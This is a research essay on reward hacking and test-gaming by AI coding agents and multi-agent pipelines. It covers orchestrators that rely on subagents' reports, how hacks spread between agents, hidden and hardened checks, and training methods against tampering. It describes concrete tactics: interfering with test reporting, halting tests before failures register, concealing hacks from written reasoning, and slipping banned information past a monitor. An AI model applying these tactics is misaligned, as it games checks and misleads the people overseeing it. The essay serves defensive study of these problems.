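The experiment would need tasks with no honest solution, such as programming tasks with contradictory tests. Otherwise a trained model might game less because it could do more of the work. The model from before training may also be too weak to find a way to game the check, so a better comparison would be a model that had trained for just as long but without rewards for gaming, as in the Qwen experiment. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to do something similar for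 serious incidents, by removing parts of a model's training data and seeing whether the misbehaviour changes.

The experiments in the previous section fill in some of the table. In ImpossibleBench, trained models cheated nearly as often with one submission as with up to ten, which suggests that training explains more of the cheating than the loop does, although even a single submission left room for feedback. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, so a developer can apparently reduce cheating as well as cause it. The small Qwen model that Chen and colleagues trained on correct tests became more likely to conform to wrong ones, so training can make a model more responsive to its check without rewarding cheating.

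For ordinary test-gaming, training seems to explain most of the difference between models, and a longer run adds a little. The Hugging Face breach looks more like the bottom row of the table. It involved very long runs, many tasks that may have been impossible, and a model whose training had rewarded going out of bounds. Changing the instructions and tools might have been enough to prevent it.

OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the earlier rule, this would raise h above zero on impossible tasks, so an honest attempt could earn some reward. But the grader must be able to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. If it often confuses them, the model could learn to collect the reward by declaring hard tasks impossible.

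## What changes when an orchestrator sees only its subagents' reports?

An orchestrator that sees only its subagents' reports controls the reports, and controls the work only as far as the reports are accurate. A thermostat depends on its thermometer in the same way, but subagents write their own reports. An orchestrator also accepts many pieces of work instead of one, so small error rates add up, and one agent's way of gaming a check can spread to the others.

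### How loops control other loops

PCT's account of layered control is called hierarchical PCT. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, trace it to the puzzle of how the brain can move a leg when spinal reflexes such as the knee-jerk automatically resist changes to the muscles they serve. Their answer is that the brain changes the reflex's reference value, and the reflex then moves the leg. This is simpler than switching the reflex off for a moment.

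Higher loops work the same way. Each acts by setting the reference values of the loops below it, and combines several of their perceptual signals into its own. Only the lowest loops produce muscle force. Powers and colleagues tentatively propose eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation to systems of ideas.

Ringing a doorbell can be described with three:

- The top loop's reference is the sound of the bell. While there is silence, the loop sets a reference for the finger, which is to press the button.
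- The middle loop compares this with the sight and feel of the finger, and sets a reference for the position of the arm.
- The bottom loops tense the muscles until the arm is in that position.

If somebody bumps the visitor's elbow, the bottom loops correct the arm. If the button is stiff and the bell doesn't ring, the top loop makes the visitor press harder. But visitors often can't hear the bell from the doorstep, so they have to go by the feel of the button, and will wait outside even when the bell is broken.

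Suppose a programmer asks an orchestrator to rebuild the invoicing software. The orchestrator divides the job into ten subtasks, such as rounding, tax and currency conversion, and each subtask becomes the reference value of one subagent. The subagents use tools, which do small jobs like changing a line in a file and return a result. The orchestrator builds its perception of the job from the subagents' ten reports and stops when all ten report success.

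### Readings and reports

In Powers's scheme, a lower loop passes its perceptual signal upward as it is. The higher loop receives the same signal that the lower loop compares with its own reference, so the lower loop can't change one without changing the other. A subagent reads its test results and then, as a separate step, writes a report. In the earlier equation, the subagent's own reading was x + t, where x is real work and t is its direct influence on the check. The report adds a third term:

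report = x + t + s

Here s is whatever the report adds to the reading. It may come from a lie or from an honest summary that leaves out a skipped test. Writing a sentence usually takes far less effort than repairing software or tampering with tests, so s may be the easiest of the three to increase.

However, the orchestrator doesn't have to accept every report as true. Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, criticises PCT for treating perception as a fairly simple series of transformations and for neglecting systems that interpret sensory signals using a model of what produced them. A language model can interpret a report in roughly this way. For example, it might flag as doubtful a report that a currency converter is finished if the report never mentions exchange rates.

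A layered controller can also give each level its own sensor. Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, built a four-level PCT controller for the video games Breakout and Pong. The top level controls the distance between paddle and ball, and its error sets the reference for the paddle's direction. The direction level sets the reference for the paddle's position, and the lowest level presses the buttons. The top level gets the distance from the screen image, so a fault in the button level can't make the ball look closer than it is. Without training, the controller scored as high as 862 in Breakout, against a human record of 864, though its average was nearer 400. Recognising finished software is harder than locating a ball and a paddle on a screen.

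### Ten small risks

Suppose the orchestrator has an independent 5% chance of falsely accepting each of the ten subtasks. The chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty subtasks, it is 64%. Keeping the risk for the whole ten-subtask job at 5% would require a false-acceptance rate of about 0.5% per subtask.

Retrying makes this worse. In the earlier example, half of all attempts were right and 5% were wrong but passed, so about 9% of accepted outputs were wrong. With that error rate, ten accepted subtasks would include at least one false pass 61% of the time.

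If the subagents share a blind spot, their false passes will tend to fall in the same jobs. More jobs will then be entirely sound and the rest will have several faults each, but the average will still be half a false acceptance per job. A later subtask may also expose an earlier mistake, for example when the tax calculation crashes on badly rounded amounts. But ten sound parts may not fit together, as Zhao and colleagues found with features that worked separately and broke in combination.

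### Accurate reports, wrong result

Two subagents can both report accurately and still leave the software broken. Suppose they edit the same function, but one has to round the tax on each line of an invoice and the other has to round it once, on the total. The two methods can differ by a penny or more. The first subagent gets its tests to pass and reports that they do. The second then changes the function and reports that its own tests pass. Both reports the orchestrator receives were accurate when written, but the software now fails the first subagent's tests.

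In PCT, two higher loops are in conflict when they send different references to one lower loop. Powers and colleagues explain that the lower loop settles on a compromise. It works properly, but both higher loops have errors that never go away, and each may push harder.

Better control doesn't help when two controllers have different targets. Suppose two thermostats share a room that would otherwise be at zero degrees. Both can heat and cool, but one is set to 20 degrees and the other to 22. With a gain of 10 each, the room settles at 20 degrees, and the second thermostat does all the heating. With a gain of 100 each, the room settles at 20.9 degrees, but the second thermostat now adds 110 degrees of warmth while the first removes 90.

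A conflict has to be resolved at the level that set the goals, because no setting of the loop in the middle can satisfy both demands. In the pipeline, that level is the orchestrator, which could choose one rounding rule, but only if it learns that there are two. If it doesn't, and keeps sending the failed subtask back, each subagent will keep undoing the other's work. Each is then in much the same position as an agent given contradictory tests, which some models respond to by gaming the tests.

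### Managers in a maze

Reinforcement learning had managers and sub-managers long before language models. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton trained a hierarchy to find a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and assigned a manager to each region. A manager can tell its sub-manager to go north, south, east or west, or to search the present region, but only the lowest level moves through the maze.

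Under their rule of reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for obeying, whether or not this helps the manager's own task. A sub-manager ordered to go south gets its reward for going south even if the order was a mistake, and gets nothing for disobeying even if it happens to achieve the manager's own goal. The lower levels can therefore learn to carry out orders before the upper levels have learned which orders to give.

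Their rule of information hiding works in both directions. A sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager received, and a manager's superior doesn't know how the manager went about it.

This resembles an orchestrator reading its subagents' reports, except that the scheme hides only the method from the manager, while a report can also hide the result. Dayan and Hinton require managers to have information about whether the conditions for completing a task hold and roughly how much effort the work took. In the maze, the program supplies the location, and a manager regains control only when the location changes at that manager's scale. A sub-manager therefore can't earn the reward for going south by reporting that it went south.

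In a 32-by-32 maze, the hierarchy started slowly but then learned to find the goal faster than a standard learner, though Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune the settings. They also warn that a manager's coarse view can omit details that determine what happens next, which can make a task impossible to solve.

Later systems relaxed the rules. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the worker maximises a weighted sum of the manager's reward and the environment's reward, so its reward also depends on the overall result. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses separate agents, and a manager's message selects the worker's reward function. In one version, the worker calculates its own reward from its observations. This resembles Codex marking its own goal complete, except that the worker must apply a formula it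 can't rewrite.

### How gaming spreads between agents

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which one agent had already learned to game the check. The check was leaky because the test program ran the agent's code and loaded its files, so a submission could interfere with the testing. For auditing, the researchers used a strict check that ran the solution separately and compared its answers with the correct ones. They counted a submission as a hack if it used one of three known methods, passed the leaky check and failed the strict one. They inspected 400 of these submissions by hand and found that all were hacks.

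To create the source agents, they first trained small open models on nearly 50,000 invented documents that mentioned the methods and described them as misaligned. They then used reinforcement learning on hard contest problems, rewarding the models for passing the leaky check. The models learned to game the check, although the instructions in this stage never mentioned gaming. Sources that had gone through only one of the two stages spread almost nothing.

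One source, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly interfered with how the test program reported results. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly stopped the tests before they could record a failure. In the audited cases, the Gemma source never revealed the hack in its written reasoning, and the Qwen source hid or disguised it 30% of the time. An orchestrator that read this reasoning instead of the code would often have missed the gaming.

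The researchers then paired the sources with ordinary models. The table shows how often some of these models produced hacks after contact with the Qwen source.

| Model | Saw ten of the source's solutions to other tasks | Also got feedback from failed tests | Shared a memory with the source | Followed the source's plans, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
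| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 59.9% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

The columns aren't comparable. The first and third give shares of submissions, the second covers only tasks where the first attempt failed, and the fourth counts a task if any attempt was a hack. No model exceeded 1% with plans from an ordinary planner.

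Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied the Qwen source's hack from code but often followed a plan that called for it. Unlike old code, which only shows what has worked before, a plan specifies what the coder should do and so, in PCT's terms, sets its reference value. Gaming can therefore spread down a hierarchy through orders as well as up through reports.

The Gemma source had less influence. When models saw only its solutions, no model copied its hacks in more than 28% of submissions. Hu and colleagues think this is because Gemma's command to stop the program looks out of place, while the extra file in Qwen's hack looks like a normal part of testing.

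The set-up made copying fairly easy. The instructions described the examples as solutions that had passed the grader and didn't forbid gaming. The ImpossibleBench results suggest that a prohibition would have lowered the rates for some models. But the count leaves out any trick beyond the three known methods.

### When it grows and when it fades

The researchers also ran chains in which the source took part only at the start. Each later coder saw k passing solutions from the coder before it. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing solutions. If x is small, the chance that a coder sees a hack is about kx. Let θ be the chance that a coder produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and u the chance that it passes after seeing none. Then

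next share of hacks ≈ R × x, where R = kθ/u

If hacking starts at a small share, it fades when R is below 1 and grows when R is above 1. With five examples and a θ of 10%, R is about 0.6 for a coder that passes 80% of its tasks without hacking, and about 1.7 for one that passes 30%. Hacking spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are few honest passes to outnumber the bad ones. Blind retrying favours false passes on hard tasks for the same reason.

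On tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro normally solved at most half the time, the researchers estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the hacked example included comments justifying the hack. Without those comments, the estimate was below 1. Along these chains, the justifications became more common and more persuasive, and the share of hacks rose. Selection could explain this without any intent to persuade, if later coders are more likely to copy hacks with persuasive justifications.

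After seeing ten solutions from the last coder in one such chain, Qwen3-235B produced hacks in 87% of its submissions, compared with 16% after seeing solutions from the Gemma source that started the chain. Mixing in enough honest solutions reversed the growth in hacking. The formula predicted that this would happen once honest solutions made up about 53% of the candidates, and hacking did decline along the chains at that level and above, though there were only three chains at each level.

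### An orchestrator with its own sensor

An orchestrator could check the subagents' work directly instead of relying on their reports. Rerunning their tests would remove s, the part that the report adds, but not t, because a gamed test would pass again. To remove t as well, the orchestrator would need a different test, such as running sample invoices through the finished software.

Rechecking every subtask would lose much of the benefit of delegating. If the orchestrator thoroughly rechecked three of the ten subtasks at random, the chance of an undetected false pass would drop only from 40% to 30%. A single test of the whole product that caught four out of five faulty results would cut it from 40% to 8%.

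But access to the work is not enough to keep an orchestrator from favoring an agent that games the check. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator assign each task to one of four coders, one of which was a source agent. The orchestrator could see the coders' earlier code as well as their records on the leaky check. Without having to game anything themselves, several models in the orchestrator's role chose the source more often than they chose an untrained version of it with the same label.

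Models that had to combine four coders' solutions into one delivered far fewer hacks when they had an honest alternative. When only the source's solution passed the leaky check, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack 23% of the time with the Qwen source and 43% with the Gemma source. When at least one other coder's solution also passed, every model's rate was below 1%.

Asking coders to check whether their own solution was genuine also reduced hacking for every coder, but most still produced some hacks. A separate verifier that read the code blocked most hacks. Most verifiers did worse when also told that all the tests had passed, so a second sensor can be less useful if it also receives the first one's reading.

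When the verifier's objections went back to the planner and coder for another try, all thirteen verifiers reduced the number of delivered hacks, several to almost zero. Even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions, which leads to extra attempts and may leave a finished task undelivered.

A verifier multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for hacks to its acceptance rate for other passing solutions. With an R of 3.4, a verifier that accepts 95% of the other solutions must accept fewer than 28% of the hacks to stop a small outbreak from growing. A verifier that rejected half of the hacks and half of the other solutions would not slow the spread.

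## Where can an outcome check be placed so that the pipeline cannot reach or predict it?

The safest place for an outcome check is a separate machine that the pipeline can't change, with test cases that the pipeline can't predict. Setting up the separate machine is mostly ordinary engineering. Keeping the cases unpredictable is harder, because a closed-loop pipeline needs feedback on its results, and every verdict reveals some information about the check.

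A pipeline has reach if it can alter the check, the check's inputs or the record of the verdict. It has foresight if it can predict what the check will test. An agent with reach can overwrite the invoicing tests, but foresight alone lets it pass them by writing software that is right only for the amounts it expects them to use.

### Keeping the check out of reach

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built a benchmark of 69 programming projects with 5 to 15 steps each. At every step the agent extends its own earlier code, for example by moving an interpreter for the Lua programming language to the next version of Lua. To test this code the grader has to run it, so the benchmark treats the code as potentially hostile:

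1. It copies the agent's files into a separate container, a sealed-off software environment where the agent never works.
2. It ignores any finished program among the files and builds a new one from the source code.
3. It runs that program under an unprivileged account, which can't read the expected answers or write the score.
4. It shuts down the agent's processes before it calculates the score.
5. It gives the step zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than expected or if grading takes too long.

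The last rule prevents the kind of failure Jeon described, where checks that never ran reported no violations.

These measures can't close every path, because the grader still has to process the agent's work. A test suite runs the agent's program, and Claude Code's /goal evaluator reads a conversation that Claude largely writes.

The benchmark also shows that an agent's own report can be a poor guide to whether a step passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. When an agent made such a report, the grader failed the step 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Some models' reports were more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall, but only 26% of those it reported as complete.

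### Making the check hard to predict

A held-out test is one that the agent never sees. In one *Multi-step SWE* project, the agent had to write software that lays out web pages. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test in one run but got the size of floats (boxes that text flows around) wrong. Only two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests. Nothing suggests that the model was gaming the check, but without the hidden tests the faulty software would have passed.

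Hiding tests doesn't work if they are already on the internet, as official test suites for programming languages and file formats usually are. Zeng, Liu and Lin therefore also use altered versions. For software that runs transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, they change the account balances and computing limits in the published tests. This changes the correct answers, so a program that has memorised the published ones fails. For tasks that reward speed, the grader generates new inputs each time and uses different inputs to measure speed and correctness.

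The invoicing tests could also generate new amounts for every run, but they would then need a trusted way to calculate the right totals. Hidden tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI had people review a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, and the reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might do this. *Multi-step SWE* tries to avoid the problem by basing both the instructions and the tests on the same published specification.

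A random audit prevents the pipeline from predicting which outputs an auditor will examine, even if it has the auditor's exact criteria. Because an audit covers only a few outputs, it can be much more thorough than a check on all of them. If 5% of accepted outputs are false passes, an auditor who examines 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Deterrence is harder to achieve. If auditors examine 10% of passes, an agent that weighs gains against losses will be deterred only if the penalty for getting caught is more than nine times the gain from gaming the check. A developer could set such a penalty during training. But a pipeline that keeps no memory of a job after it ends has nothing to lose by being caught, so auditing it is mainly useful for measuring how often its check is wrong.

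### What each verdict gives away

Suppose a hidden check consists of 1,000 yes/no questions, and a program with no information about the subject submits 100 random lists of answers. After each list, the check reports only whether more than half of the answers were right. If not, the program flips every answer in that list. It then takes the majority answer to each question across the 100 lists.

The combined answers will score about 60% on the hidden questions, even though the program never altered the check or read a question. They would score only 50% on new questions. With 1,000 lists, the score on the hidden questions rises to about 79%, because each list, reversed where necessary, is right on about 51.3% of them and the vote adds up these small advantages.

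This is adaptive overfitting, in which each result influences the next output until the output fits the particular hidden cases better than it fits the subject those cases were meant to test.

A simple bound shows how bad it can get. Let N be the number of different histories of verdicts that the pipeline could receive, and n the number of hidden questions. The pipeline can finish with at most one output per history. If the questions are a random sample, then with 95% probability the score of the final output overstates its true accuracy by no more than

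√((ln N + 3) / 2n)

With 1,000 hidden questions, this gives:

| What the check returns | Possible histories | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 1 | 4 points |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass, up to 20 tries | 21 | 5 points |
| Above or below half, for 20 submissions | 2²⁰ | 9 points |
| Above or below half, for 100 submissions | 2¹⁰⁰ | 19 points |
| The exact score, for 20 submissions | 1,001²⁰ | 27 points |

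A pipeline that receives only "fail" until it passes therefore learns very little about the check. Blind retrying can still produce false passes, but the feedback doesn't guide the pipeline towards them. Detailed feedback reveals far more. A report of which of 40 tests failed has about a trillion possible versions, and the pipeline may get one every round. But withholding this detail also makes it harder for an honest agent to find its mistakes.

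Statisticians have designed ways to give some feedback while leaking less about the hidden data. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe a procedure for an analyst who can see one dataset but not a second, the holdout. The analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a model is, and the procedure works out the answer on both sets. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns the one from the analyst's own data, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they clearly disagree, it returns the holdout's answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

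Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the holdout needs about

n ≈ √B × ln m / τ²

cases, where m is the number of questions, B is the budget of disagreements and τ is the error the analyst will tolerate. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of disagreements only with its square. Dwork and colleagues tried the method on random data in which nothing could predict anything. An ordinary holdout, used repeatedly, seemed to confirm a model with more than 60% accuracy, while the reusable one correctly put it near 50%.

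A coding pipeline could apply the idea by letting the agent run the public tests freely and telling it about the hidden tests only when it does clearly worse on them than on the public ones.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed *The Ladder* (2015) for machine-learning competitions with a public leaderboard. It shows a new score only if a submission beats the best so far by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of 5 percentage points and a starting score of 50%, the score can change at most ten times. Fewer than one random list in 1,000 would change it, so the scores give almost no information that the voting trick could use. A thousand submissions can then produce about 2⁷⁸ possible score histories instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which limits the overstatement to 17 points.

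For k submissions scored on n hidden questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score shown is at most about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). When every submission gets a precise score, an attack can overfit by about √(k/n). With a million hidden questions and 100,000 submissions, and ignoring constants, the error bound is about 3 points, while the attack can overfit by about 32. The guarantee is weak for small test sets.

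Software tests fit this theory only loosely. Programmers choose them by hand, so they are not a random sample, and a single missing case can matter more than all the others. An agent can also guess what a sensible tester would check before it has received any verdict. But the theory's practical advice still applies. Whoever runs the pipeline should decide in advance how many verdicts the hidden check will return and how much detail each will contain, and should replace the hidden cases once it has returned them all.

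### Attacking the check before the agent does

Builders can also look for a check's weaknesses themselves. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated this with three AI agents in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. One tries to pass the check without doing the task. Another repairs any weakness the attack reveals. A third attempts the task honestly, to confirm that the repaired check still accepts real solutions. The cycle repeats until the attacker gives up or the budget runs out.

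KernelBench tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips. On this benchmark, repairs made by a weaker Gemini model cut the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0% and by Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to 0%. These figures come from a single task, although the other tasks share its check. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, which are more varied, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell only from 39% to 17%, and the share of its honest attempts that passed also dropped, from 76% to 65%.

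On KernelBench, the final check at first rejected every honest attempt as well as the attacks. Rejecting everything would by itself produce an attack success rate of 0%. The team had missed the problem because, to save time, it tested the repairs against one reference solution instead of using an honest agent. It then had an AI agent loosen the repairs, after which 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's passed, and the attacks still failed.

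In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers improved the method. They first moved each check into a separate environment, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original check | Isolated | Isolated and repaired |
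|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks by a model that could read the check | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation removes much of the attacker's reach, and it more than halved the success rate of unaided attacks. It made almost no difference when the attacker could read the check and so predict its results almost perfectly. Even after all the repairs, an attacker who could read the check succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 12% for one who could not. Much of the protection here comes from secrecy, which security engineers usually advise against relying on because secrets get out.

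The repairs did little harm to honest work because the researchers tested each one on known good solutions and a fresh honest attempt, and had an AI reviewer look for changes to the task. Without these precautions, only 71% of honest attempts passed. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, the full method still lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate from 92.5% to 84.5%.

All the attackers had instructions to attack, so these rates measure what the models can do, not how often they would do it unprompted. The sample also left out tasks that the small model couldn't solve, and the incentive to game is strongest on hard tasks. It is also unclear how many checks are vulnerable. Both papers report an audit that produced 3,632 successful attacks, but the earlier one counts 323 vulnerable tasks out of 1,968 and the later one 409 out of 1,860.

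### Training without a reward for tampering

Two other designs leave the check within reach and change the training, so that the agent gains nothing by interfering with it.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces decoupled approval. Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. A supervisor would score working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the system records. In ordinary training, working then earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training reinforces tampering.

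Under decoupled approval, the agent chooses two actions independently. It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other, called the query. If the agent tampers half the time, the extra 10 from tampering is added equally often to queries about working and about tampering. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering 5. This preserves the true difference of 1, so training strengthens working.

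The researchers tested this in a simulated building where the agent collected apples. The feedback depended on the positions of blocks that the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
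| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself, because the agent no longer gained from arranging later chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A different learning algorithm gave a similar pattern, with tampering falling from 26% to 12%. Most of these figures are averages of only two training runs.

The proof assumes that tampering raises the score of every query by the same amount. A change that made a test suite easier for all programs to pass would roughly fit this assumption, but a change that favoured one program would not. The method also needs a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term consequences without seeing them. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, and a person would be slower and less reliable.

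*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses gaming that takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so if an agent writes weak tests and then passes them easily, training reinforces writing weak tests. Under myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), each action gets credit only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

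In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the program, earning rewards for valid tests and for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its measured score rose while its programs did badly on held-out tests. MONA used the same rewards at each step but led to a lower measured score and better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to give training something to improve.

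In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used the summaries to decide on the applications. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality missed the hints. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

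MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step, such as writing the expected answers into a program. It also rules out good plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players and turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems.

MONA also fits awkwardly with closed-loop pipelines. Its overseer has to judge whether a plan looks good before seeing the outcome, but a pipeline that retries depends on learning the outcome. When the researchers based approval on results instead, by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the gaming came back. An agent trained with MONA would still read every failed verdict if someone put it in a retry loop.

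### Does the check have to keep changing?

The Qwen team doubts fixed checks because of an argument in *The Verification Horizon* that any check only approximates what people want, and that a stronger model is better at finding where the two differ. Builders would therefore have to keep improving the check as long as the model improves.

The paper supports this with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. But a check doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject whatever it can't verify, as a proof checker does, though this means rejecting some good work. A bigger obstacle than the theorem is that nobody can state the purpose of most software formally and completely.

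The Qwen team's experiment doesn't settle the question either. It compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor, so it can't show that a fixed monitor would have failed. The tampering detector in Uesato and colleagues' experiment is a better test. It fired in 98% of episodes with an agent that had never trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to tamper without setting it off, and did so in 46% of episodes. This is what the Qwen team would predict, though the result comes from one detector in one simulated building.

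The hardened checks are partial evidence against the claim. Small models built them, and stronger models then attacked them while the checks stayed fixed. The attackers had only modest success when they couldn't read the check, but none of them had trained against it. The claim seems right for checks that a model trains against for a long time, but too strong for a check that returns only a few verdicts, without explanation, on work whose purpose someone can state exactly. A hidden check can also become unreliable after too many queries, even if the model doesn't improve.

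Changing a check can also make it worse. The Qwen team rewrote the instructions for an AI evaluator five times to help it pick the best of up to four programs. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 67% by the fourth version, then fell to 60% when the fifth added more rules. Under earlier versions, the evaluator had sometimes repaired a program before grading it, or excused its failures. In the KernelBench work, one round of repairs happened to restore most of Gemini's honest passes, but within two rounds the check was rejecting everything again because the old fault had been copied back into it from other tasks.

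The Qwen team notes that expert review is faithful to the purpose and hard to game, but too expensive to use on every output. Ordinary users are plentiful, but most of their replies give no clear sign of whether the output was good. In more than half a million exchanges between engineers at the team's company and a coding assistant, about 20% of replies after the opening request showed that something was wrong and 3.5% showed approval. Experts could still examine a random sample of the outputs that passed, provided that the pipeline has no access to the selection until the work is finished.

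## Does "controlling perception" add anything to formal analyses of reward tampering?

Perceptual control theory (PCT) adds little to the mathematics of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Formal work already shows why an agent might falsify its observations and how to remove the incentive, and PCT does neither. PCT is more useful for pipelines in which nothing maximises a reward. Researchers could also adapt PCT's test for the controlled variable to find out what an AI agent is holding steady.

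Searches have found no paper that applies PCT to the gaming of outcome checks. Moore uses the theory as a framework for machines that communicate, which is a different problem. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues from thermodynamics and predicts that simulated agents will hack their rewards because they lack the motivation that living things generate for themselves. But Olds's rats had that kind of motivation and still pressed the lever.

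### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it replace anything it observes with whatever it prefers to see. They compared four agents: one that seeks reward, one that seeks to reach a goal as soon as possible, one that seeks to predict its next observation, and one that seeks knowledge. They argued that all except the knowledge-seeking agent would choose to use the box.

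Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out the argument for the reward-seeker. Let P be the agent's estimate of the chance that the box exists, and m the average reward it can earn without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ mP + (1 − P)

The box is therefore the better choice whenever P is above 1/(2 − m). An agent that can earn 0.8 honestly will use the box once it is more than 83% sure that it exists, and it can explore until it is that sure. (Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.)

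Of the four, the goal-seeker most resembles a pipeline that stops at its first pass. It can reach its goal only once, and the sooner the better.

Hibbard's remedy is to make the agent value states of the world, as it understands them, instead of observations. The agent first learns a model of its environment from what it has seen and done. Its utility is then

utility = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × value of the state)

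In one of Hibbard's examples, three switches turn on and off in a nearly fixed pattern. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but it doesn't, because the pattern breaks at random in 1% of steps and its guesses would get worse if it couldn't see the actual switches. After 69 steps without seeing them, the pattern has about a 50% chance of having broken at least once.

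The protection depends on the agent's need for information. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would place no extra value on continuing to look. The agent's model must also contain whatever the designer wanted it to care about. Two worked examples also don't prove that the protection works in general. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page on the same idea, acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that agents without one will have much simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

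### Two kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, which turns information into a reward, from tampering with the information that function receives. It analyses both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can aim to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain makes the aim possible but not certain.

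In one example of reward-function tampering, an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The mistake is corrected if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also change the reward function directly, and an ordinary reward-maximiser changes it so that both rocks and diamonds earn a reward, then collects them all.

The remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its present reward function. Under this rule, changing the function brings no reward by itself. But an agent that expects its later self to follow a corrected function will avoid the user so it can keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues solve this by having the agent plan as if its present function would govern all its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid the correction or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds. This result holds only if the reward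 function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and scores the state of the world, not its own settings.

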